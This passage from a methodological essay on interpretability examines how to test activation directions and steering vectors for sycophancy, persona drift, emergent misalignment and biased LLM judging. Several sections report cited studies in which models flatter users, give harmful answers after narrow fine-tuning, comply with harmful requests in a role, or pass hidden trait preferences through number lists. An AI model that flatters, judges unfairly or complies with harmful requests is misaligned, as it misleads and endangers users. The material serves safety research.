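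The role prompt also stayed in place for the second request, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer. Comparing first replies within a single role would show whether the projection has any predictive value beyond the role's name.

### Measuring both versions on the same text

When a researcher compares two versions of a model, each on its own responses, both the model and the text change. The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Each version processes both sets of responses, and the values are average projections onto a flattery direction.

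| | Responses written before training | Responses written after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Model after training | 1.3 | 4.0 |

When each version of the model reads its own responses, the projection rises by 3.0, from 1.0 to 4.0. But the old model's projection also rises by 2.4 when it reads the new responses, so most of the shift comes from the different text. On identical text, the two versions differ by only 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which responses they read.

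The 2.4 is still evidence of a change in behaviour, because the trained model wrote those words, but anyone could have found that change by reading them. Comparisons between prompts have the same problem. In Sun and Zhang's games, altruistic responses contain altruistic language, so a high average projection over response tokens may just be another rating of the text.

Recording activations on the prompt, before the model has written anything, avoids this problem. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* when studying emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code, then compared each prompt's activation before and after training.

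Researchers tested whether training changed the activations on new prompts in the same way as on the training prompts. They reconstructed the change on each new prompt from the average change on the training prompts and the 128 directions along which those changes varied most. With last-token activations, the cosine between the reconstructed and actual changes was about 0.7 to 0.9. Projecting onto 128 random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space would typically give about 0.16.

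The new prompts in one experiment were 1,414 questions of the kind people ordinarily ask chatbots, so narrow training affected activations well outside its subject. But the high cosines do not show that the changes represent harmfulness, because they would also be high if fine-tuning moved the activations on every prompt in similar directions, whatever the training examples contained.

Training on good examples would help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues had suitable models, trained on chemistry questions from Stack Overflow with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets of answers made the models more harmful, the downvoted ones more so, but the activation comparison did not include these models. Including them would show how much of the change also occurs when the training answers are good.

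Their results are also a reason for caution about correlations across prompts. Activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted 22% to 52% of the variation in how harmless the answers to different questions were afterwards. Some questions are apparently more likely than others to get a harmful answer once the model has changed. Projections after training could therefore correlate with harmful answers even if no prompt's activations had moved along the direction. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the change in each prompt's projection with the change in the model's behaviour on that prompt.

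### When training moves every prompt

Even on identical text, training may move all activations together. Suppose the average projection onto a flattery direction changes as follows:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that invite flattery | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The projection for prompts that invite flattery rises by 1.5, but the projection for neutral prompts rises by 1.2. Only 0.3 of the increase is specific to prompts that invite flattery. In general, with $\bar p_T$ and $\bar p_N$ as the average projections for trait and neutral prompts, the specific change is

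$$\big(\bar p_T^{\text{after}}-\bar p_T^{\text{before}}\big)-\big(\bar p_N^{\text{after}}-\bar p_N^{\text{before}}\big)$$

Models fine-tuned for different traits can share a large part of their activation shift. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 models, each fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B-Base to have a different trait, and measures each model's average change in activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes had a positive cosine similarity, largely because of a common axis that accounted for about half the length of each change.

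This held even for traits that predict opposite behaviour, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources. With the resource-acquiring model's change as the reference direction, the caring model would also have shown a positive shift. A positive shift can therefore follow from fine-tuning on almost anything. After the common axis was removed, changes for opposite traits were no more opposed than changes for random pairs. The traits may still have their own directions, because the neutral prompts may have given the models little opportunity to express them.

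### When the neutral change is the finding

Subtracting the change on neutral prompts can also hide a real change in the model's tendency. Suppose training has made the model flatter everyone, including people who ask for a train timetable. Its projection would then rise on neutral prompts too, and subtracting 1.2 from 1.5 would remove most of the effect. Subtracting the shared offset removes a bias that is present on every prompt for the same reason.

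In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that activation changes on unrelated text can reveal what a model learned. They studied 33 models, each finetuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. For each model, they averaged the activation change over 10,000 web texts at each of the first five token positions. They then identified words associated with the average change and generated text by steering with it.

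An AI agent given this information and five prompts to the models identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the information. One model had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the words associated with the change in its activations on ordinary web text included "cat" and "kitty". A researcher who subtracted that change as meaningless drift would have removed this evidence.

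Narrower training left stronger traces. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly weakened the traces in narrowly trained models. Subtracting the neutral change is therefore most likely to hide traces in models trained on a single subject, and researchers often use such models as test cases.

A neutral training run can help interpret the 1.2 in the flattery example. The researcher trains another copy of the original model with the same settings, amount of text and format, but without flattery in the examples. If this copy also moves by about 1.2 on neutral prompts, fine-tuning alone explains the change. If it moves by only 0.1, most of the change comes from the flattering examples. The flattery-trained model's answers to neutral prompts would then show whether it flatters people in those answers.

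Comparisons between versions also assume that the direction has the same meaning in both. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors for evil and sycophancy kept changing during a model's initial training, mostly early on, and that these changes corresponded to different forms of the trait. Suppose a trait doubles in strength from 1 to 2 while its direction turns by 60 degrees. Its projection onto the old direction is $2\times\cos 60^\circ=1$, the same as before. Computing the direction separately in each version and comparing the two would reveal the turn.

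### A decoy direction

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested a shift between models against several controls. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had each copy generate lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, had it generate its own, and repeated the process for ten generations. A filter removed everything except digits and punctuation, so no later model saw a word about owls. Earlier research had found that preferences can pass between models through such data, but had studied only one step.

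To build a reference direction, they measured how training on owl text had changed the activations at the last token of 20 prompts about choosing an animal. For each of the three chains, they averaged the directions from the other two chains' owl-trained models. They then used 20 other prompts to measure how each later model's activations differed from the original model's, and projected that difference onto the reference direction. Each comparison used the same text for both models, and none of the prompts mentioned owls.

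The preference for owls weakened over ten generations but did not disappear. The first generation named an owl in 56% of responses and the tenth in 21%, while the original model never named one in 300 responses. Projections in the tenth generation were roughly 90 to 100, still 56% to 58% as large as those of the owl-trained models. In a control chain that started without owl training, the average projections were between −0.95 and 0.13. Training on lists of numbers therefore does not by itself move a model along this direction, although the control chain ran for only two generations.

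The projections were much less reliable for predicting whether a model would name an owl. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt used in training, the tenth generation named no owls in 180 responses, yet its projection stayed positive on every prompt. The same models did name owls with the system prompt, so the shift was evidence of a tendency they expressed only in some contexts. But in another chain, where the preference did not pass to later models, the projections with the system prompt averaged 25 to 31, close to the averages of 26 to 31 in the three successful chains without it. Similar shifts can therefore occur in models that retain the tendency and in models that do not show it in either context.

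An auditor usually doesn't have other models with the suspected trait, so Vo and colleagues also built directions from the original model alone. One was the difference between the model's activations on prompts about owls and prompts about dolphins. The most useful control was a decoy direction, the difference between its activations on two different sets of prompts about dolphins. Because both sets are about the same animal, the decoy captures only differences in wording and sampling noise.

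| Direction | Projection of tenth-generation models |
|---|---|
| Owls minus dolphins | 11.8 to 14.3 |
| Dolphins minus dolphins (decoy) | 11.7 to 12.2 |

Projections onto the owl direction were hardly larger than those onto the decoy direction. When Vo and colleagues split neutral activations into halves and used the differences between the halves as directions, the 95th percentile of projections onto those directions was between 9.1 and 13.0. A researcher with only the owl direction would have seen a positive shift and correctly concluded that the models were biased toward owls, but the size of the shift would not have justified that conclusion.

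Comparison with a random direction would not have exposed this problem. In a space with 3,600 dimensions, a change of length 100 typically has a projection of less than 2 onto a random direction, so a projection of 12 would look large. But differences between prompt averages tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, and fine-tuning probably moves activations along some of the same directions. A decoy built by the same method is therefore a stricter test, and it requires only a second set of prompts about the same concept.

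### Topic and time in conversations

Lu and colleagues also used the Assistant Axis to study drift during conversations. Another language model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional support and the nature of AI. They averaged the activations of the replies at each turn and projected the averages onto the axis. The models stayed close to the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in those about emotional support or AI. This happened in all three models tested, with three different models playing the user.

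The comparison with coding shows that many turns alone are not enough to cause the drift, but it does not show that drift builds up over time in the other conversations. A person in distress may reveal more in the tenth message than in the first, so later replies may differ because they respond to different messages. The average at each turn also covers only the conversations that lasted that long, which may differ from those that ended early. Changes in reply length could also affect the averages.

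Their results also suggest that the latest user message strongly affects the projection of the reply. For each model, they converted about 15,000 user messages into vectors that summarise their meaning, and used these to predict the projection of the reply that followed. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection. Some of this could come from the subject alone, because messages about code differ from messages about grief.

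The latest message explained only 10% of the variance in the change from one reply to the next. This does not show that the rest of the change came from gradual drift, because successive messages tend to be similar and a single message contains little information about how it differs from the previous one.

In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who helps people trade on inside information. The projection fell when the user asked about the broker's past and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, returning to the normal range after several of them. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had complied with every earlier harmful request. Here the projection and the behaviour changed together, and neither drifted steadily in one direction.

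A researcher could separate the effect of time from that of topic by putting the same emotional message at turn 1 and at turn 12, after eleven turns of small talk. If the two replies have similar projections, the message explains the apparent drift. Repeating the test with eleven earlier turns about the user's problems would show whether the earlier subject also affects the projection.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used fixed test questions instead of the model's replies. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. At successive points in a conversation, they added a question with each possible answer and measured how well the probe's direction separated the two. True answers to basic science questions stayed on the true side throughout conversations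 about AI consciousness and about chakras (centres of energy in the body, according to some spiritual traditions). But answers to questions about the subject of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, switched sides.

Both types of question came after the same text, so the length of the conversation alone cannot explain why only one type reversed. The model did not need to have written the earlier replies. Lampinen and colleagues replayed scripts by other authors as though the model had taken part, and these had similar effects. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. The researchers suggest that the model adapts to the role the conversation gives it.

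The reversal could mean that the model now treats the false answer as true, or that in this context the direction tracks which answer suits the role instead of which is true. Lampinen and colleagues had tried to rule out one form of the second explanation. An instruction to give opposite answers had reversed their first direction, so they added examples with that instruction to the probe's training data. The new direction did not reverse under the instruction, but it still reversed during conversations. A flattery direction computed from single prompts could change in the same way, so it needs testing on flattering and neutral replies that come after conversations as long as the ones under study.

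## Does steering along the direction show that it carries the bias?

A projection can correlate with a bias without influencing it, because both may depend on something else in the prompt. For example, a role instruction can move a reply along the Assistant Axis and separately make the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Steering keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the activations. If adding a multiple of a direction makes a model flatter people more and subtracting it makes the model flatter them less, something along that direction affects flattery.

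Steering doesn't identify which feature is responsible. For a small push of size $\alpha$ along a reference direction $r$, the change in a behaviour score $Y$ is approximately

$$\Delta Y\approx\alpha\,(g\cdot r)$$

where $g$ is the gradient, a vector that gives how quickly the score rises along each coordinate of the activation. A difference of means is a sum of features, and any of them may raise the score. Suppose a flattery direction consists of 0.96 units of warm tone and 0.28 units of agreement with the user, in perpendicular directions, and that a judge's flattery rating rises by 1 for each unit of either. A push of size 1 raises the rating by 1.24, and about three quarters of this comes from the warm tone.

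In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a component of only $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.016$ along any given feature, so the same push along a random direction would change the rating by about 0.02. The flattery direction has more than 50 times the effect, although it mostly represents warmth. Comparing against random vectors tests whether any push of that size would change the behaviour, but not whether the property the direction is named after is the cause.

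### Cues that change a model's answer

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that such directions affect behaviour. The paper studies seven cues that can lead a model to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. They include a remark from the user that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact that points to a wrong option, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fabricated earlier turn in which the model has already chosen an answer. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and came from five families.

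The model answered each question with and without the cue. An answer "flipped" if the model was right without the cue but chose the cue's option with it, and "resisted" if the model was right both times. The reference direction is the mean activation at the last prompt token for flipped answers minus the mean for resisted ones. Both sets of prompts contain the cue, so the subtraction cancels the effect of its presence. The labels describe what the model did rather than what the prompt asked for.

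To test the direction on new material, they computed it from three question datasets and applied it to a fourth. The AUROC measures how well the projections rank flipped cases above resisted ones, where 0.5 is chance. For steering, they subtracted the direction at every layer and counted how many flipped answers became correct. For each model, they chose the strength that corrected the most flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of the resisted answers correct.

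| Model family | AUROC on held-out datasets | Flipped answers recovered | Resisted answers still correct | Recovery compared with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.82 | 20.1% | 94.8% | 4.3 times |
| Gemma | 0.78 | 14.6% | 97.7% | 13 times |
| OLMo | 0.76 | 15.7% | 92.8% | 9.9 times |
| Llama | 0.74 | 7.4% | 96.4% | 31 times |
| Mistral | 0.69 | 13.2% | 90.4% | 8.9 times |

Random directions recovered less than 5% in every model. On the same questions without the cue, accuracy was 94% to 98% with steering and 99% with random directions, so steering did little general damage.

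The direction might have represented a particular letter, because the cue pointed to some letters more often than others. Gupta and colleagues therefore balanced the letters within the flipped and resisted sets and repeated the analysis on the datasets that were large enough. The average AUROC changed by at most 0.041 in any model, and no change was statistically significant.

The signal was also weak in models that lacked the behaviour. In four of the five families, the pretrained model (before it learns to act as an assistant) flipped less than 4% as often as the finished one. In those four pretrained models, adding the cue to the questions raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the finished models, the direction's AUROC was 0.20 to 0.31 higher than that of random directions.

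The flipped questions may still differ from the resisted ones in the model's initial confidence. A model is easier to flip when it only slightly favors the right answer, so the direction could partly represent low confidence. The researchers checked for differences between the questions using the pretrained models' activations, but the finished model's confidence is more relevant. They could compare flipped and resisted questions on which the model was equally confident before the cue was added.

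Steering could also recover correct answers by chance. If it only made a model drop the suggested option and choose at random among the other three, a third of the changed answers would be correct. Reporting the fraction of changed answers that became correct would help to rule this out.

Gupta and colleagues also subtracted each bias's direction while testing the model on the other biases:

| Direction subtracted | Llama: answers recovered | Qwen: answers recovered |
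|---|---|---|
| The bias's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another bias's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

A bias's own direction worked best on average, but the directions for other biases gave 74% of its advantage over a random direction in Llama and 63% in Qwen. The directions could share a feature, such as readiness to follow the context. However, directions for different biases in Llama had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.07, so either any common part is small or the directions affect the answer in different ways. A single direction pooled from the other biases also predicted flips less well than the bias's own direction in every case evaluated.

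These results cover one-letter answers that the models give without reasoning first. In a pilot where the models reasoned first, the direction was much weaker and largely perpendicular to the original.

### Biased judges

Language models also grade other models' answers, and irrelevant cues can bias the grades. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models score answers from 1 to 10, then added cues that left the substance unchanged. One cue was a statement that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Cues meant to lower the score did so by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, depending on the model, while cues meant to raise it had little effect overall.

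They estimated each cue's direction from answers whose scores the cue had moved strongly, using a threshold of two points. One of several estimators they tried, the first principal component of the changes in activation, had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the mean change at layer 25. The steering results should therefore roughly apply to differences of means too.

The table shows how much adding directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations changed its scores when it graded answers without a cue. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points scores must move to turn one distribution into the other.

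| Cue | Its own direction | Directions from other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author belongs to a disliked group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Marks of poor citation | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Answer is unrefined | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

For the three cues tested, subtracting a cue's direction from biased cases removed 52% to 62% of the gap between the biased and original score distributions. Asking a language model to rewrite the answers neutrally removed 9% to 15%. On three benchmarks left out of its training, a simple predictor based on projections onto these directions identified answers whose scores a cue would lower with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

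Directions from other cues had 39% to 45% of the effect of a cue's own direction, and 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of random directions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the directions share a component and that each also has a part specific to its cue. The citation result is less clear than it looks in the table, because its 1.62 came from a classifier's direction at layer 30, whereas the swapped directions were principal components at layer 31. The citation cue's own principal component reached at most 0.84, which is not far from 0.71.

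The shared component may represent a lower score rather than bias. Every direction in the swap test came from cases selected because the score fell, using the activation at the last token, just before the judge writes the number. The difference between the activations would then include the effect of being about to write a 4 instead of a 7, whatever the reason, and the test cannot separate this effect from bias. A direction computed from answers that deserved a lower score would be a better comparison. If subtracting it restored the biased scores equally well, the correction would not be specific to bias.

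At least 93% of the steered outputs were still valid scores, but that does not mean they were good judgements. Under steering along the reviewer cue's direction, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the original ones, compared with 0.95 for random vectors. The written cue itself lowered the correlation to 0.51, and the researchers did not allow steering to lower it below that. Steering moved the scores about twice as far as the written cue did (3.43 compared with 1.66). It therefore shows that steering along this direction is enough to lower scores, but not that the cue normally lowers them this way. Xu and colleagues limit their causal claim in the same way.

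### Random directions that also reduce bias

Huang and colleagues obtained a much less specific result with cognitive biases. They studied four families of bias in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B: errors of judgement such as anchoring, sensitivity to the order of two items, social stereotypes, and a preference for the first option in a list. Their first probes were more than 99% accurate, even at the first layer, but only detected an instruction that appeared in one of the two prompt sets. When the instructions were matched in structure, the probes still averaged 97.8% accuracy, although the remaining difference in wording could explain this.

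Subtracting the difference of means reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. But random directions and directions perpendicular to the learned ones also reduced it, and the learned directions reduced it by only 1.6% more. Directions from a different family of bias lowered the bias score by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.14 for the family's own directions, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.61$).

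A random push can make bias appear much lower by making choices less consistent. In the list questions, the models picked the first option about 78% of the time, compared with 36.8% for random choices. In the test of order, an answer counts as biased if the model picks the first item in both orders. Llama did this in 56% of cases and Qwen in 66%, compared with 25% for random choices.

Qwen's losses are consistent with this explanation. Its average score on 25 ability tests fell by 19.0 percentage points when it was steered against judgement errors and by 10.8 points when it was steered against order effects. Llama's average fell by less than one point, so general damage is less likely there, although a small disturbance could change close decisions without affecting easier questions.

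Huang and colleagues interpret the transfer between families as a sign that their directions capture a broad structure related to bias. Because random directions also work, general disturbance of the model is a simpler explanation for most of the effect. But a $p$-value of 0.61 does not show that the two kinds of direction are equivalent, since a study with few or noisy measurements could easily miss a real difference.

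### A vector for the opposite answer

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a control that addresses both problems. They compare a vector with one built the same way for a competing target and specify in advance how small a difference counts as negligible.

Xu and Sun built a vector for each of two theories of ethics. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the rule it follows, and in act utilitarianism it depends on the welfare the act produces. Lying to a friend may be wrong under both theories, but for different reasons. To build the Kantian vector, Xu and Sun asked a model to resolve each dilemma twice, once with a definition of Kantian ethics and an instruction to apply it, and once with a neutral request for a decision and its reasons. The vector is the average difference between the two activations at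 the last token. They built the utilitarian vector from the same dilemmas.

An instruction to apply Kantian ethics asks for an ethical theory and names a particular one. A neutral request does neither, so the difference of means contains both effects. Comparing the Kantian vector with the utilitarian one removes what the two instructions share, including the request for an ethical theory.

A separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every response from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning and again for utilitarian reasoning. The rubric gives credit for applying a theory to the case and none for merely naming it. If $Y_K(v)$ is the Kantian score under vector $v$, the Kantian vector's specificity is

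$$\text{Spec}(K)=Y_K(v_K)-Y_K(v_U)$$

Suppose both vectors raise the Kantian score by 0.30 because they increase ethical reasoning in general, and the Kantian vector raises it by another 0.05. Compared with a random vector that has no effect, the Kantian vector would raise the score by 0.35, but only 0.05 of that increase would be specific to the Kantian vector.

One vector might also be stronger than the other. Suppose the Kantian vector has 1.2 times the general effect of the utilitarian one and neither has a specific effect. If the utilitarian vector's general effect is 0.30 on the Kantian score and 0.20 on the utilitarian score, the two specificities are 0.06 and −0.04. Xu and Sun report the average of the two, which is 0.01 here because most of the error from unequal strength cancels.

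They set the threshold for a useful effect at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half of one point on their rubric. An upper confidence bound below this threshold for the average specificity is positive evidence that any specific effect is too small to be useful. This equivalence test gives more information than finding no significant difference.

### Instructions separated the theories but vectors did not

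Xu and Sun tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B on eight dilemmas not used to build the vectors. In each model they tried three ways of computing the vector, each at two strengths. All 18 combinations fell below the threshold. They then tested the mean-difference vectors on 24 more dilemmas at the higher strength. The table gives the results for all 32 dilemmas.

| Model | Average specificity of written instructions | Average specificity of vectors | Upper bound for vectors | Pairs of vectors that gave identical responses |
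|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The results with instructions show that the models can distinguish the theories and that the scoring can detect the difference. In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo's answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. Instructing it to reason as a Kantian changed the scores to 1.00 for Kantian reasoning and 0.00 for utilitarian reasoning. Steering with either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector left both scores at 0.83, and the two steered answers were nearly the same.

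The choice of scoring model does not matter for identical responses, because any consistent judge would give them the same scores. In Llama and OLMo, most of the identical pairs differed from the unsteered response, so the two vectors had changed it in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered response, so its result partly reflects steering that was too weak to change the response.

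The steering may have been too weak in the other models too. The longest vector in this experiment was between a sixth and a half as long as the average change in activation that the instruction itself produces. Xu and Sun therefore also tested longer vectors. At twice the length of that change, average specificity was 0.06 in Llama and 0.05 in Qwen, though these estimates were too uncertain to rule out an effect of 1/12. It reached 0.14 in OLMo, but the quality of the responses had fallen below the researchers' limits. Both vectors lowered OLMo's utilitarian score at that length, and the Kantian one lowered it further.

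### The shared and specific parts

The geometry helps to explain the result. Any two vectors can be written as

$$v_K=s+d,\qquad v_U=s-d$$

where $s$ is their average and $d$ is half their difference. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine of $c$, the specific part $d$ has a share of $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. The cosines were 0.85 to 0.90, so the specific part made up only about 5% to 8%.

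Xu and Sun compared the shared part with the effects of other instructions. It resembled the effect of a request to apply an unnamed ethical theory more than the effect of a non-moral paragraph of similar length. Three other ethical theories also shared it. The part common to the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with this shared part. The shared part therefore seems to represent a request to apply some framework, whether or not the framework is ethical.

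Adding the shared part alone moved responses towards Kantian reasoning in all three models. The shift was between a seventh and a third as large as the one from written instructions. Random vectors of the same length also caused a shift, about a tenth as large as the one from instructions, because disturbing the models lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Someone who tested only a Kantian vector could therefore conclude that it worked, even though the utilitarian vector would have pushed the model the same way.

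The specific part gave more control on its own. At its natural length, it had about a tenth of the instructions' effect, no more than a random direction as long as the full vectors. At higher strengths, it reached between a quarter and four tenths of the instructions' effect without an unacceptable loss of quality, while a random direction of comparable length reached at most an eighth. Subtracting one theory's mean from the other's gives this direction without the shared request.

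### Optimism and pessimism

Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones passed the same test. The cosine between them was only 0.2 to 0.5, so by the formula above the specific part makes up 25% to 40% of each vector's squared length. Each vector moved responses towards its own tone. At twice the natural length, average specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, well above the threshold in all three models. With a second scoring model, it was 0.18 to 0.27.

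The tone result shows that the method can produce specific vectors and that the test can detect them. Researchers need to measure how much each pair of targets shares, and a failure for ethical theories does not imply a failure for flattery or prejudice.

The study also covers only three models of seven to nine billion parameters, dilemmas in English, and vectors computed by contrasting an instruction with a neutral request. Gupta and colleagues compared flipped and resisted answers, which had no such difference in instructions, so their directions need not contain a similar shared part. No human scored the ethical reasoning, and the two scoring models agreed only weakly about Kantian reasoning, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.34. In the main experiment, their scores led to the same conclusion for every vector that both scored, but in some later tests of the specific part alone, the second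 model's scores showed no movement towards the intended theory.

### A readable difference with little control

The difference between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was small but larger than expected by chance. It accounted for 3.8% to 5.8% of the squared length of a set of 16 such vectors. When Xu and Sun randomly swapped the Kantian and utilitarian labels within dilemmas, this share fell below 0.23% in 95% of the swaps. The activations therefore contained readable information about which theory the instruction had named, but adding that information back at its natural strength had little specific effect.

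One possible reason is that an average over dilemmas fits individual dilemmas poorly. But adding the difference between a dilemma's own activations under the two instructions worked no better than adding the average.

They then replaced the activation of the last prompt token, at every layer, with the one it has under the full instruction. This necessarily reproduces the model's prediction for the first token of its response. But over the whole response, the Kantian and utilitarian replacements differed in average specificity by no more than 0.02. When the instruction is in the prompt, every later token can attend to it. The replacement supplies only one token's activations, so later tokens cannot attend to the instruction. A direction at the last token can thus be easy to read even if much of the model's behaviour depends on activations at other tokens.

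### What a failed intervention leaves open

A failed intervention does not prove that the model lacks the property, because it may have been applied at the wrong layer. In Llama, the ethics vectors reached the threshold at layer 26 at their natural length, with an average specificity of 0.09, but not at layer 20 or layer 28. The success at one layer among many tests may have been chance, but a study of a single layer could have missed it. The best layer for reading may also differ from the best one for steering. Huang and colleagues usually found the highest probe accuracy at layer 40 of 80, while their chosen steering settings used layers 0 to 15.

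The steering strength may also be wrong. Gupta and colleagues selected strengths ranging from 0.1 in Llama and Mistral to 8 in Gemma. In Llama, a strength of 0.1 recovered 7.4% of flipped answers and a strength of 0.5 recovered 29.2%. The higher strength must have spoiled more than 10% of the resisted answers, or they would have selected it under their rule. A low recovery rate can therefore result from a strict limit on how many resisted answers steering may spoil.

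When we add a fixed vector, we also assume that the property has the same effect in every context. Suppose a model flatters only when the user wrote the draft and sounds anxious. Steering towards anxiety would not increase flattery on prompts about someone else's draft, even though anxiety contributes to flattery when the draft is the user's own. Testing the two kinds of prompt separately would reveal this interaction.

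The model may also represent the property without using it, as a fair model can represent stereotypes. Removing the information would then change nothing. Or the model could store the same information in several places, so that the other copies still produce the bias after one is removed. A single failed intervention does not distinguish these cases.

A failure is more informative if a similar intervention succeeds under the same conditions. In Xu and Sun's experiments, the tone vectors changed responses at the same layer and at the same multiples of their natural length. This makes a general fault in the steering less likely, and the remaining explanations concern the ethical theories or how the model represents them.

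### What each control can exclude

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of matching length | Any push of that size has the same effect | Another feature in the direction causes the effect |
| A vector for a competing target | The effect comes from a request, template or feature common to both targets | The effect comes from something peculiar to one target's prompts, such as its wording |
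| Held-out datasets | The direction or its strength suits only the original questions | The same confound occurs in every dataset |
| Checks of output quality | Damaged answers count as less biased | Steering changes another property but leaves the answers fluent and accurate |

A single random vector is a weak control, as is a single random set of attention heads, because the effect can vary between draws. In the judge study by Xu and colleagues, the average effect for the reviewer cue was 0.31 across five random draws, and the largest was 0.49.

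Held-out questions are needed to test the choice of steering settings as well as the direction. Xu and Sun first tried their vectors on four development dilemmas, where three settings raised the target score by about 0.09 to 0.10 and met their criterion for usefulness. On the eight held-out dilemmas, the same settings lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.07. When many settings are tried on few dilemmas, some settings will look useful by chance.

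For a flattery direction, one possible competing target is a direction for harsh criticism, computed from the same drafts with instructions of the same form. Each response needs separate scores for praise and criticism. If both vectors make the model praise and criticise more, both probably encode a request to evaluate the work. If the flattery vector increases praise and the criticism vector reduces it, the flattery direction contains something more specific than that request, although honest praise for good work could still account for part of the effect. Including drafts of known quality would help to separate flattery from deserved praise.
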